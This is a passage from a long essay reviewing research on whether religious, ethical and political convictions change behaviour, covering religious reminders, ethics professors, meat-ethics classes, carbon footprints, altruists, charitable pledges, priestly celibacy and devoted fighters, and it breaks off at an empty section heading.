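If religion affects people mainly when something reminds them of it, their behavior should vary with the day and the place. Neil Malhotra tested this in 2010 with people bidding in auctions for secular charities. According to his abstract, reposted in Hot Air's *Are religious people nicer on Sundays?* (2014), religious people were more likely than others to respond to an appeal to keep bidding "for charity", but only on days when they visited their place of worship. On other days religiosity made no difference. Religious people didn't respond to an appeal to bid for competitive reasons, so having more free time on Sundays doesn't seem to explain the result.

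Benjamin Edelman (2009) found a similar pattern in American subscriptions to online pornography. In regions where more people said they regularly attended religious services, a smaller share of new subscriptions began on Sundays. But these regions bought about as many subscriptions overall as other regions, so people seem to have put off subscribing until another day. Edelman compared regions, not individuals, so he couldn't show that the churchgoers were the ones who waited.

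Duhaime (2015), in *Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?*, gave shopkeepers in the markets of Marrakesh a choice about money and found that they were more generous when the Islamic call to prayer, which they can hear five times a day, was audible. This is better evidence about daily life than most laboratory experiments on reminders, because the shopkeepers were at work and the reminder was one they hear every day. It also suggests that the effect is brief, since if one call made people generous until the next, it would hardly matter whether they could hear it at that moment.

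Reminding people of religion in laboratory studies has had mixed effects on their behavior. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported that people gave away more money after unscrambling sentences that contained words such as "divine", but a preregistered replication by Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) found no such effect. More direct reminders may work better. PsyPost's *Religious priming has robust effects on the behavior of religious people* describes a review that found the strongest effect when the reminder came from people's surroundings, such as when they were questioned in plain view of a church. In *God Salience Increases Christians' Generosity to Both Ingroup and Outgroup Members* (2022), John Michael Kelly reported six preregistered studies with 8,181 people in all. Christians gave more after he told them to think about God, and gifts to people outside their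 religion rose as much as gifts to fellow Christians. But participants may have guessed what he expected, especially in the three studies where they divided money both before and after the instruction.

Reminders of a creed can also prompt less generous attitudes. *Does Religious Priming Induce Greater Prejudice* (Snell, Zuckerman and Le, 2022) combined 44 experiments, with 11,330 people in total, and found that religious reminders slightly increased negative attitudes toward groups such as Muslims and gay people (r = .06).

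The best-known study of believers and circumstances suggests that a reminder of religious teaching may not be enough to change what believers do. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The experimenters had told some students they were late, others they were just on time and others they had a few minutes to spare. About half were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured man whom two religious officials have passed by. The rest were to speak on careers.

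| | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 8 | 63% |
| On time | 22 | 45% |
| Late | 10 | 10% |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 19 | 53% |
| Talk on careers | 21 | 29% |

Darley and Batson concluded that being in a hurry affected whether students helped and that the topic of their talk had no significant effect. Only the first conclusion is well supported. Students whose talk was on the parable helped nearly twice as often as the others, and the sample was so small that the results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in helping to an increase of about 50 percentage points. Anthony Greenwald made much the same criticism in 1975.

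The study had no comparison group of nonreligious students, so it cannot show whether the students' faith made a difference. Those who hurried past were also on their way to keep a promise to the experimenter. Still, the study suggests that people who have chosen to train for religious work may fail to do what they would recommend in a sermon, even when it would take only a few minutes and cause only some embarrassment. Only one of the ten late students helped, so even this conclusion needs a larger replication.

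### Fasting, diet and alcohol

Most creeds are vague about how much kindness is enough, but many are exact about food and drink. A Muslim who eats lunch during Ramadan without an excuse knows that he has broken the fast. If Ainslie's reasoning about personal rules is right, believers should follow the clearest religious rules most reliably.

The Pew Research Center reported in 2012 that a median of 93% of Muslims across 39 countries said they fasted during Ramadan. People probably exaggerate about fasting, as they do about attendance at religious services, but some evidence doesn't depend on what they say. Douglas Almond and Bhashkar Mazumder (2011) found in Michigan birth records that babies of Arab mothers weighed less if the pregnancy had overlapped with Ramadan. Because Ramadan falls about eleven days earlier each year, the season can't easily explain the difference. Many of the mothers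 must have been fasting, although Islamic law generally lets pregnant women postpone the fast. Filipe Campante and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2015) found that economic growth in Muslim countries slows when Ramadan falls at a time of year with longer days, and so longer fasts.

These effects come from millions of people going without food and water when they could easily eat in secret. The effects are hard to explain if people profess religion mostly for show, although families who fast together would notice some lapses.

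Evidence on alcohol is thinner. In Pope's data, 32% of Latter-day Saints, whose church forbids alcohol, visited a liquor store at least once, the lowest rate of any religion he examined. The rate was 46% among people who never attended services and 60% among Jews, whose religion permits alcohol. The 32% may overstate how many committed Latter-day Saints buy alcohol at these stores, because Pope counted as a Latter-day Saint anyone who attended one of the church's services even once and went to no other kind of service more often, and because people can enter a liquor store without buying alcohol. The difference between groups may also partly reflect access rather than belief, since many Latter-day Saints live in Utah, where the state runs the few liquor stores.

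Compliance varies widely within a religion too. In a 2013 Pew survey of American Jews, 92% of the Orthodox said they kept a kosher home, compared with 31% of Conservative and 7% of Reform Jews. Reform Judaism leaves the dietary laws largely to individual choice, so most Reform Jews who don't keep kosher aren't failing to live up to what they profess. The Orthodox figure is high partly because people who stop keeping kosher may stop calling themselves Orthodox.

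A clear religious rule isn't always enough to change behavior. The Catholic Church forbids artificial contraception as plainly as Islam forbids eating before sunset in Ramadan. Yet Rachel Jones and Joerg Dreweke (2011) estimated that 98% of sexually experienced Catholic women in the United States had at some time used a method the church forbids. Obeying the ban could change the course of a woman's life, whereas a fast ends each evening. Many Catholics also think the teaching is wrong. Defenders of the partial view can explain the difference by how much more the ban demands. Defenders of the story view can point out that people keep the fast, which their neighbors also keep, and ignore the contraception ban, which their parish can't check.

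Religious people may also put more weight on rules than on kindness. In *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care*, Saroglou and Craninx (2020) reviewed research on moral values, including 45 studies of what people consider morally important, and concluded that religiosity goes with a restrictive morality centered on social order more than with care for others. If so, researchers who test believers mainly on generosity to strangers will underestimate how far faith governs their behavior, because many believers don't regard such generosity as the center of their faith.

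### Belief, company or reminder

A religion can change what people believe, whom they spend time with and what they are thinking about when they make a choice. The studies differ in which of these changed, though more than one changed in every study. The Philippine classes strengthened belief a little without increasing attendance, and had no clear effect on how people treated their neighbors. Sunday shopping laws and clergy scandals changed attendance, and drinking and giving appear to have changed with it. The shopkeepers learned nothing new from the call to prayer and did not join anyone because of it, but they were more generous while they could hear it.

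This is some evidence that company and reminders matter more for everyday conduct than small differences in belief. Belief still seems necessary, since a call to prayer would presumably have little effect on a shopkeeper who thought Islam was false. Pregnant women who fast when they could postpone it also seem to do more than their community strictly requires, though many may feel pressure from relatives.

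Whether influence through a congregation counts as an effect of religion is partly a matter of definition. *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality* (2012), a comment on a skeptical review by the psychologist Luke Galen, raises the question of whether norms and social support should count as part of the religious factor. Under the definition used here, a project governs conduct if the conduct would change without it. Someone who drinks less because of friends at church, and goes to church because of their faith, would probably drink more if they lost the faith and the friends with it. But if they then joined a running club whose members seldom drink, they might drink as little as before. Gruber and Hungerman's results suggest that a churchgoer who stops attending because the shops are open may also start drinking more, without having given up any belief.

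## Whether philosophical and political convictions change conduct

People who reach a moral or political conviction by argument often lack the friends and weekly reminders that churchgoing can provide, so they are a better test of what belief can do by itself. Aristotle held that the point of studying ethics is to become good. If he was right, people who study ethics for a living should behave better than their colleagues, or at least stick more closely to their own principles.

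### Ethics professors and their colleagues

Eric Schwitzgebel, who proposed that most people aim for moral mediocrity, has tested this with another philosopher, Joshua Rust. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, all at universities in five American states. The professors first rated how good or bad various acts were, then answered questions about their own behavior. Where possible, Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked what the professors did, by looking up their votes in state records and sending them emails that seemed to come from students.

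| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating mammals was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Votes per year, from state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to the student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The figures for votes and emails come from larger samples that included professors who didn't answer the survey. None of the differences in behavior was statistically significant. The emails also showed that the professors' own reports were unreliable. About half said they replied to every student email, but among the 122 who said so and had received all three test emails, only 31% answered all three.

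In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures of conduct, including giving blood and leaving trash at conferences. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. Ethicists' conduct also didn't match their own opinions any better. The average correlation between opinion and conduct was .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for other professors.

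Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behavior. The result on meat is weaker evidence against that idea than it looks, though. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who thought eating mammals was bad had eaten mammal meat the evening before, compared with 51% of the rest. Since 60% of ethicists thought it was bad, we would expect 34% of them (0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 51%) to have eaten it if their opinions made the same difference. The actual figure was 37%, but the survey was too small to distinguish this from 34%, or to show that ethicists' opinions made any difference. Opinions and eating habits may also be correlated because people who don't much like meat find it easy to condemn.

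Ethicists might have behaved worse than their colleagues if they had never studied ethics, although Schwitzgebel and Rust know of no reason to think so. A bigger problem is that ethics professors haven't necessarily resolved to live by ethics. Some study it because they find the problems interesting. The surveys are therefore better evidence of whether reflection improves conduct than of whether professed projects govern it.

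Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other professors on nearly all the issues, except that they held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it. About 30% of the ethicists said they were strict vegetarians, close to the 27% in the American survey. But professors in general ate less meat in the European sample, and the two samples differed much more than ethicists and their colleagues did within either one, so where and when professors lived seems to have mattered more than whether they taught ethics.

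### Principles that depend on the order of the cases

Reflection might at least give people stable principles, even if they don't always follow them. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, whose theory of rationalization came up earlier, tested this with puzzles that moral philosophers know well. In the most famous, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is acceptable to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man in front of it. The doctrine of double effect offers a justification for this distinction because the death is a side effect in the first case and a means of saving the five in the second.

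In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders, such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people and whether to divert the trolley toward one person instead. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles they went on to endorse. Someone who reads about pushing first may condemn it and then, to be consistent, condemn diverting the trolley too. They then have less reason to accept the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Someone who reads about diverting the trolley first may approve of it, object to pushing, and need the doctrine to explain the difference.

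Some philosophers had expected training to protect their judgments from irrelevant influences, a reply that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this further in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. They made some philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The order of the cases affected these philosophers' judgments as much as it affected those of philosophers who answered without these steps. The effect was also just as large among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue.

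So people can be wrong about how settled their principles are, even when they work on principles professionally. That is a problem for the view that a person reasons out a life project and then applies it. But a principle may still affect what someone does once they have adopted it. A philosopher who became a vegetarian because of the order in which she read two articles would still be eating differently. On Bratman's account of planning, she would have a policy about what she eats and wouldn't work out her principles again at every meal.

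These are also cases that philosophers chose because intuitions about them conflict. Views about lying to a friend are probably harder to move.

### What a class on eating meat changed

Comparisons between professors can't show how studying ethics affects a person's behavior, because professors aren't randomly assigned to their specialties. Schwitzgebel reviewed earlier research on whether ethics classes affect behavior and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations that he could reanalyze. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought there was too little evidence to conclude much.

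*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. The researchers assigned some students to study the ethics of eating meat and the rest to study charitable giving. Each group read an article and had a 50-minute discussion, with the option of watching a video. The researchers then obtained anonymized records of what students bought with their campus meal cards. According to *Scientific American*, the students didn't know about this part of the study.

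Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the other students. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. Of the students who had studied meat ethics, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but few students redeemed them and no effect was detectable.

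The fall in purchases is surprisingly large compared with the change in opinion. If the class persuaded an extra 14% of students, and those students had been buying as much meat as everyone else, they would all have had to stop buying it to produce a 7-point fall (0.14 × 52% ≈ 7%). That seems unlikely. Some students who already thought eating meat was wrong probably started acting on it, and others may have cut back without changing their opinion. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference. It could have been the argument, the pictures of farms or an admired teaching assistant.

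In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), 730 students in three classes read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism. Half also saw a video with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with or without the video. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, but stayed constant among students who hadn't had the teaching. The design was weaker than the first experiment's because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students and, since everyone in these classes studied meat, had to find comparison students elsewhere.

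In the longest study, *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) randomly assigned students to a 50-minute talk on the harms of eating meat or a talk on an unrelated subject, and tracked more than 100,000 meal choices in the college cafeteria. Students who heard the talk on meat chose meat 5.6 percentage points less often, and the difference showed no sign of disappearing over three years.

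This is a remarkable result for a talk of less than an hour, but moral conviction may not explain all of it. The talk covered the risk of heart disease as well as climate change, so some students may have been looking after themselves. The cafeteria also made changing easy, since it always offered plant-based meals at the same price as the others, according to Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time*. The partial view predicts an effect in these circumstances, where the rule is clear and following it is easy. The same reasoning might explain why meat was the exception among German-speaking ethicists, since "eat no mammals" is a much more definite instruction than most in moral philosophy.

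### Green identities and carbon footprints

Researchers can test environmentalists in a different way, by estimating how much greenhouse gas a person's whole way of life produces. Moser and Kleinhückelkotten's *Good Intents, but Low Impacts* did this for 1,012 Germans. People who identified more strongly as environmentally minded reported more green behavior, but income was the best predictor of carbon footprints, and the role of identity was ambiguous. People with a strong green identity tended to emphasize actions with relatively small benefits, as Kalmus's friend did with the reusable bottles.

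*Limited overlap among behavioral tasks, pro-environmental propensity, and carbon footprint*, a preregistered study of 575 people in England, also found no link between environmentalist identity and a smaller carbon footprint. In *Measuring carbon capability beyond the carbon footprint*, people who knew more about climate change did have somewhat smaller footprints, but the association with income was six times as strong. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with an additional 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

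Income affects the size of people's homes and how far they go on vacation, so a rich environmentalist can live more modestly than her neighbors and still emit more than a poor person who never thinks about the climate. To see the effect of her conviction, we have to compare her with people about as rich as she is. The German analysis accounted for income, and identity still had no clear effect.

Rich people may also be willing to spend money on the climate but not to give up comfort. University of Bath's *Rich Brits blamed for high emissions* reports that top earners in Britain were far more likely than others to adopt electric cars and heat pumps, but were unwilling to compromise their lifestyles. The survey included only 43 people from the wealthy group it targeted. If the pattern is real, it fits the partial view, though what counts as a small sacrifice differs from person to person.

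Climate researchers are an extreme case, because they fly more for work than other academics although hardly anyone knows more about the harm. According to the University of Bath's summary of the flights study, family commitments and the availability of low-carbon options predicted how much academics flew better than concern about the climate did. Climate change professors flew more than any other group. But Axios' *Climate scientists are frequent flyers* (2020) notes that climate researchers were less likely than others to fly long distances for leisure. Fatigue from work travel probably doesn't explain this, since academics who flew a lot for work generally flew a lot for leisure too. Climate researchers therefore seem to hold back where their jobs don't require them to fly.

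### Idle convictions, or convictions at work elsewhere

One explanation for the footprint studies' findings is that green convictions don't affect behaviour. *Green Against Greed?*, an essay from Sociology Lens, argues that cultural elites' environmental views are selective and belong to a broader taste for distancing oneself from material wealth. Someone might disapprove of sports cars for much the same reason as gold taps. This applies the story view to a class of people instead of an individual.

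The other explanation is that the convictions work through votes, jobs and donations, which a carbon footprint doesn't include. A person who thinks emissions depend mainly on laws has a good reason to campaign for better laws and not worry much about her own heating. In an article from the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Kristian Nielsen argues that people of high social status can do a lot for the climate by using their connections to influence policy and other people's behavior. Kim, Eom and colleagues (2024) cite research in which beliefs about climate change predicted support for climate action better among higher-status people than among lower-status people. A randomized trial with 1,845 students at French universities found that a three-hour climate workshop raised support for costly policies, such as a tax on beef and a ban on short flights, by 7 percentage points.

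But supporting a policy requires little of a person. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs and some kinds of meat from closely confined animals, at a time when most eggs sold in the United States came from caged hens. A single vote almost never decides the result, so people could vote for higher grocery prices without making them noticeably more likely. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what they would have paid on their own. It is better evidence that they sincerely supported the ban, because nobody could impress others with a secret vote. Once the ban took effect, it changed what everyone bought, including people who had voted for it but would never have paid extra by themselves.

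Donations and careers are more telling, because the person has to give something up. The evidence on ethicists counts against the second explanation. They were the group most in favor of giving to charity, but Schwitzgebel and Rust found that, among those who gave anything, ethicists reported giving 3.7% of their income and professors outside philosophy 3.6%. When the researchers offered to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey, ethicists were no more likely to respond. Political philosophers also did not vote more often than other professors.

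Climate researchers have a better claim to be acting on their convictions, since they spend their working lives on the problem, though some may have chosen the field because they liked physics. Effective altruists have a stronger claim still, because they often pledge a tenth of their income to the charities they think do the most good. Whether environmentalists in general act on their convictions is an open question, because the footprint studies didn't record what people gave or how they voted. Researchers could settle much of it by comparing the emissions and donation receipts of people with the same income but different convictions. If an environmentalist flies as much as her neighbors and gives no more than they do, she can't say that she contributes through donations instead.

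## People whose lives follow a chosen cause

Some people give up money, comfort or safety for a cause and keep doing so for decades. They are the best evidence that professed life projects govern what people do, since a wish for food, sex or status would hardly explain forty years of unpaid work for strangers. But researchers usually find such people after they have acted, which makes it hard to tell whether commitment to the cause led them to act.

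### Twenty-three moral exemplars

For *Some Do Care* (1992), the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon asked scholars and religious leaders to help define a moral exemplar and to nominate Americans who fit. The criteria, listed in Polat's *I and Mine*, included acting in line with one's principles, being willing to risk one's own interests for them, and being realistic about one's own importance. Colby and Damon then interviewed 23 exemplars. One was Virginia Durr, who came from a well-off white family in Alabama and accepted segregation until she went to college in Massachusetts, where she had to eat with a Black student or leave. She later spent decades campaigning for voting rights, and in 1955 she helped bail Rosa Parks out of jail.

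Colby and Damon concluded that self and morality had merged in these people, who saw little difference between what they wanted for themselves and what they thought was right. Many said they hadn't needed courage, because they had never seriously considered doing anything else. They weren't unusually sophisticated moral thinkers, and about half scored no higher on a standard test of moral reasoning than ordinary adults often do. This fits the finding that ethics professors behave much like their colleagues.

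The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem. Consistency between principles and actions was one of the criteria for choosing the exemplars, so Colby and Damon were likely to find it. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't say how many people feel just as united with a cause and do little for it. The link is modest in the general population. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer (2016) pooled 111 studies and found a correlation of about .22 between moral behavior and how central morality is to a person's sense of self.

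Most exemplars developed their goals gradually rather than picking a cause and then carrying it out. Colby and Damon report that friends and allies often drew them into more demanding work. Durr's project may still have governed what she did once she had it, but other people played a large part in her taking it up.

### Ambition in the service of others

Jeremy Frimer, Lawrence Walker and colleagues (2012) had experts rate how moral figures from *Time* magazine's lists of influential people were, then compared speeches and interviews by those rated highest and lowest, about 30 people in all. They coded each passage for agency, meaning concern with power and achievement, and communion, meaning concern for other people, and for whether the speaker treated each as a means or an end. For example, a politician who wants to win an election to improve schools is using agency as a means to communion,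 while one who wants to win to control the party is using agency as a means to more agency.

The highly rated figures, such as Gandhi and Nelson Mandela, often talked about power and achievement, but mostly as ways of helping others. The low-rated ones mostly treated power as a way to get more power. If the speeches reflect real motives, a person can use a drive for status to serve a project without suppressing it.

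Most politicians say they want power to help people, so speeches are a poor guide to motives. But the low-rated figures had the same reason to say this and apparently said it less. A bigger problem is that the experts knew these people largely through their public words and reputations, so they may have given high ratings to the figures who talked most about others. The ratings and the coding would then partly measure the same thing.

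Walker and Frimer (2015), in *Developmental Trajectories of Agency*, interviewed 140 Canadians, from children to middle-aged adults, about their lives and ultimate goals. Agency was the dominant ultimate goal among the youngest but not among the middle-aged, and the older groups more often used agency to benefit others. People may learn to do this as they age, but the study compared different people at each age, so the generations may differ instead.

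Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that character explains heroic conduct at all and attribute it mainly to the situation, a view that Walker (2023) discusses. An earlier study by Walker, Frimer and William Dunlop (2010) suggests that this view is right about some people but not others. They examined Canadians who had won national awards for bravery or long-term caring, and found that some had distinctive personalities while others seemed quite ordinary.

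### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who hadn't. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the donors had a larger right amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and other emotions, and responded more strongly to fearful faces and less strongly to angry ones. People with psychopathic traits tend to have a smaller amygdala and weaker responses to fear. A later experiment, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, compared people's brain activity while they waited for pain with their activity while a stranger waited for it. The two were more alike in donors than in other people. Brain studies with so few participants often fail to replicate, but larger studies of behavior are consistent with these findings.

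Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, compared 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice to help others with 207 controls who hadn't. Participants answered personality questionnaires covering traits such as honesty-humility, which is low in people who exploit others for gain, and personal distress, the tendency to become upset for oneself in an emergency. Some also chose between keeping money and giving it to someone else. The table shows where each group differed clearly from the controls.

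| | People | More honesty-humility | Less discounting of others | Less personal distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a kidney to a stranger | 132 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gave a kidney to a specific person | 68 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gave bone marrow or stem cells | 55 | Yes | No | No |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Won a medal for a heroic rescue | 27 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gave part of their liver | 12 | No | Yes | No |

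The money choices measured social discounting, which means caring less about people the more distant they are. It follows the same kind of curve as Ainslie's discounting of delayed rewards:

v = V₀/(1 + kN)

Here v is how much the chooser would give up for another person, V₀ is the undiscounted amount, k is the discounting rate, and N is the other person's place on an imagined list of the 100 people closest to the chooser. If V₀ is $80 and k is 0.06, the chooser would give up about $11 for person 100, who may be little more than a familiar face. Rhoads and colleagues' estimates imply that k was about a quarter as large among people who had given a kidney to a stranger. With k at 0.015, the chooser would give up $32 for the same person.

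The altruists didn't stand out for empathy, agreeableness or boldness, which earlier researchers had proposed as explanations. Members of the public expected them to be more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious than other people, but Rhoads and colleagues found they differed only in being less selfish.

### A cause or an unusual temperament

A person can have all of these traits without having a life project. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 other people and found that the only differences in their moral concerns were that donors cared more about harm and more strongly endorsed helping everyone impartially. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (2026) mentions that people who make such sacrifices give reasons ranging from religious faith to utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize everyone's welfare. If people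 with such different beliefs do similar things, a shared temperament explains their behavior better than any one belief does.

Unusual concern for strangers may be a drive, since people can have it without choosing it. That is a problem for the view that professed life projects govern what people do, and also for the view that hidden motives are usually selfish. Rhoads and colleagues argue that a wish for reputation or returned favors can't fully explain such large sacrifices.

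But donating a kidney takes more than a drive. Donors have to find a hospital, pass medical and psychological tests and arrange time off work, which requires the kind of planning Bratman describes. A rescuer who jumps into a river has no time to plan. David Rand and Ziv Epstein (2014) collected statements from 51 people who had won medals for risking their lives, and readers judged that most had acted on intuition. Temperament may explain most of what rescuers do, while a donor or an aid worker also needs a goal that lasts for months or years. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026), which compares such altruists with effective altruists, is consistent with this account. Concern for others could make someone want to help, and a creed could then determine whether they give a kidney, a salary or a career.

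The sacrifice might also have changed the person's traits. Rhoads and colleagues think this is unlikely, because altruists who judged themselves by what they had done might rate themselves as especially compassionate, and they don't. But the researchers took all their measurements after the sacrifice, so they can't rule it out.

### A tenth of one's income

A public pledge is easier to test, because researchers can start with everyone who made it. Giving What We Can, a charity with close ties to effective altruism, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life to charities that do the most good. According to Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, 59% of pledgers recorded a donation with the charity in their first year, and about 30% did so five years after pledging. The percentage who record a donation t years after pledging follows this curve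 closely:

P(t) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

The share of people still recording donations falls to 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. Most people who stop do so early, and the share then levels off for the rest of the roughly ten years of data.

Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some with no recorded gifts may still be giving. In one survey, 28 of 48 pledgers with no recorded gifts in 2023 said they had donated to highly effective charities, but only about 10% of such pledgers had replied. Whitfield followed up with 50 who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure, always zero, and two others said they had donated but not how much. If those few replies were typical, about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Some who gave nothing said they lacked income or planned to resume later.

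The results look much better in surveys that people choose to answer. *EA Survey 2018 Series* found that, excluding students, members of Giving What We Can reported giving a median of 10% of their income in 2017, compared with 2.2% for other respondents. People who keep a pledge are probably more willing to answer questions about it than people who break it.

Giving What We Can relies partly on these evaluations to raise money, so it would benefit from high retention figures. Its figures are more believable because they are lower than the ones it had published before. Its *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that pledgers drop out even faster, though those who stay give more over time.

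A large minority of pledgers, then, seem to keep their commitment for years and give substantial sums. Using pledgers' own answers, Whitfield estimates that only a third of their donations happened because of Giving What We Can. This is compatible with a larger project guiding their giving, since people who had already decided to give had good reason to sign. The 2025 evaluation also found that people who had first taken a temporary trial pledge were much more likely to keep the lifetime one. Practice may have strengthened their commitment, or the trial may have screened out people who would have quit.

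### Half a billionaire's fortune

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) checked how far the original American signers and signers who had died had kept the pledge. They calculated each signer's gifts as a share of gifts plus remaining wealth. Among living signers from 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had passed 50%, with an estimated $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The combined wealth of the 32 original signers who were still billionaires had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation.

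*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) ran under a headline saying that only nine of 256 signers had followed through. That is unfair to living signers, who can still keep the promise in their wills, and Collins and colleagues didn't assess all 256. Signers who have died are a better test. Collins and colleagues report that eight of 22 deceased signers gave away at least half of their wealth and 13 gave less, which leaves one person unaccounted for. Some estates were still unsettled.

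Everyone who supplies figures on this pledge has a stake in them. Collins and colleagues work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on large fortunes, and broken promises help its case. They relied on public announcements and news reports, so they will have missed secret gifts. The Giving Pledge, which doesn't track what its signers give, told Lutz that the report left out gifts to foundations, but the report did count them. They make up about 80% of the $206 billion that Collins and colleagues estimate the original signers gave. Counting these gifts is, if anything, generous, because donors often control their foundations and the money may take years to reach a working charity.

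Signing the pledge also isn't a good guide to who gives most. Fortune (2026) cites *Forbes* estimates that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his fortune and Buffett 30%, though Buffett has given more money in total. The pledge has a definite threshold but no deadline before death, so a signer can sincerely intend to keep it and still give little this year.

### Vows of celibacy

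Catholic priests promise to give up sex, which sets a chosen project against a strong drive. The rule is clear, but breaking it is easy to hide. The best-known estimate comes from Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former priest, who thought that only about half of priests were abstinent at any one time. According to an article from QUT, an Australian university, he estimated that 20% were sexually involved with women, 15% were involved with men, and another 8% were experimenting. The rest of those who weren't abstinent had occasional encounters.

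Sipe had counseled and interviewed 1,500 clerics over more than 25 years, according to Soulsman (2005). The sample is large but not random, and priests who seek counseling may well find celibacy harder than others do. Sipe was also a critic of how the church handled celibacy. According to an article on Beliefnet (2002), it is self-serving for men who renounced celibacy to attack those who still try to keep it. The church would prefer to believe that most priests keep their promise, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many do.

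Even if Sipe was right, the promise would have had a large effect on behavior. Half of priests would be going without sex at any given time, probably a far larger share than among other men their age. However, some men may choose the priesthood because they have little interest in sex.

Studies that cover only serving priests overestimate how well celibacy lasts, because they miss priests who openly gave up the promise and resigned to marry, rather than breaking it in secret. Beliefnet (2001) reports an estimate by the sociologist Dean Hoge that 10–15% of new American priests in the 1990s left within five years. In a survey of 72 who had left, nearly half named loneliness and celibacy as great problems.

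### Causes people will fight for

A cause can govern a violent life as well as a generous one. The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues study "devoted actors." *What Sustains Wars* (2025) defines them as people who share cherished values with a group to which they feel viscerally united. Psychologists call this feeling "identity fusion." To measure it, they show people pictures of a small circle labeled "Me" and a larger one for the group, with different amounts of overlap. People who pick the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused.

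Devoted actors say they would make extreme sacrifices. According to *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2021), people who refuse to trade a value for any material benefit are more willing to endorse dying for it, letting their families suffer for it or carrying out a suicide attack. But people can endorse an attack in an interview without sacrificing anything.

Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) came closer to studying actual conduct by surveying members of revolutionary battalions in Libya in 2011. Among frontline fighters, 45% felt more closely bonded to their battalion than to their families or any other group, compared with 28% of those who only provided support. This bond, called identity fusion, may have led men to go to the front, or it may have formed because they fought together. There is evidence that shared suffering can cause fusion, though the title of *Shared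 dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) indicates that the effect wears off.

Whether such fighters act for the cause or for one another is also unclear. In *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* (2022), military cadets who felt spiritually stronger were more willing to sacrifice themselves, and loyalty to their group accounted for much of the link. But a soldier who stays at his post for his friends may have enlisted for the cause. The cause would then affect his conduct mainly through the company he keeps, as faith affects the churchgoer's drinking.

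### The people who signed up and didn't go

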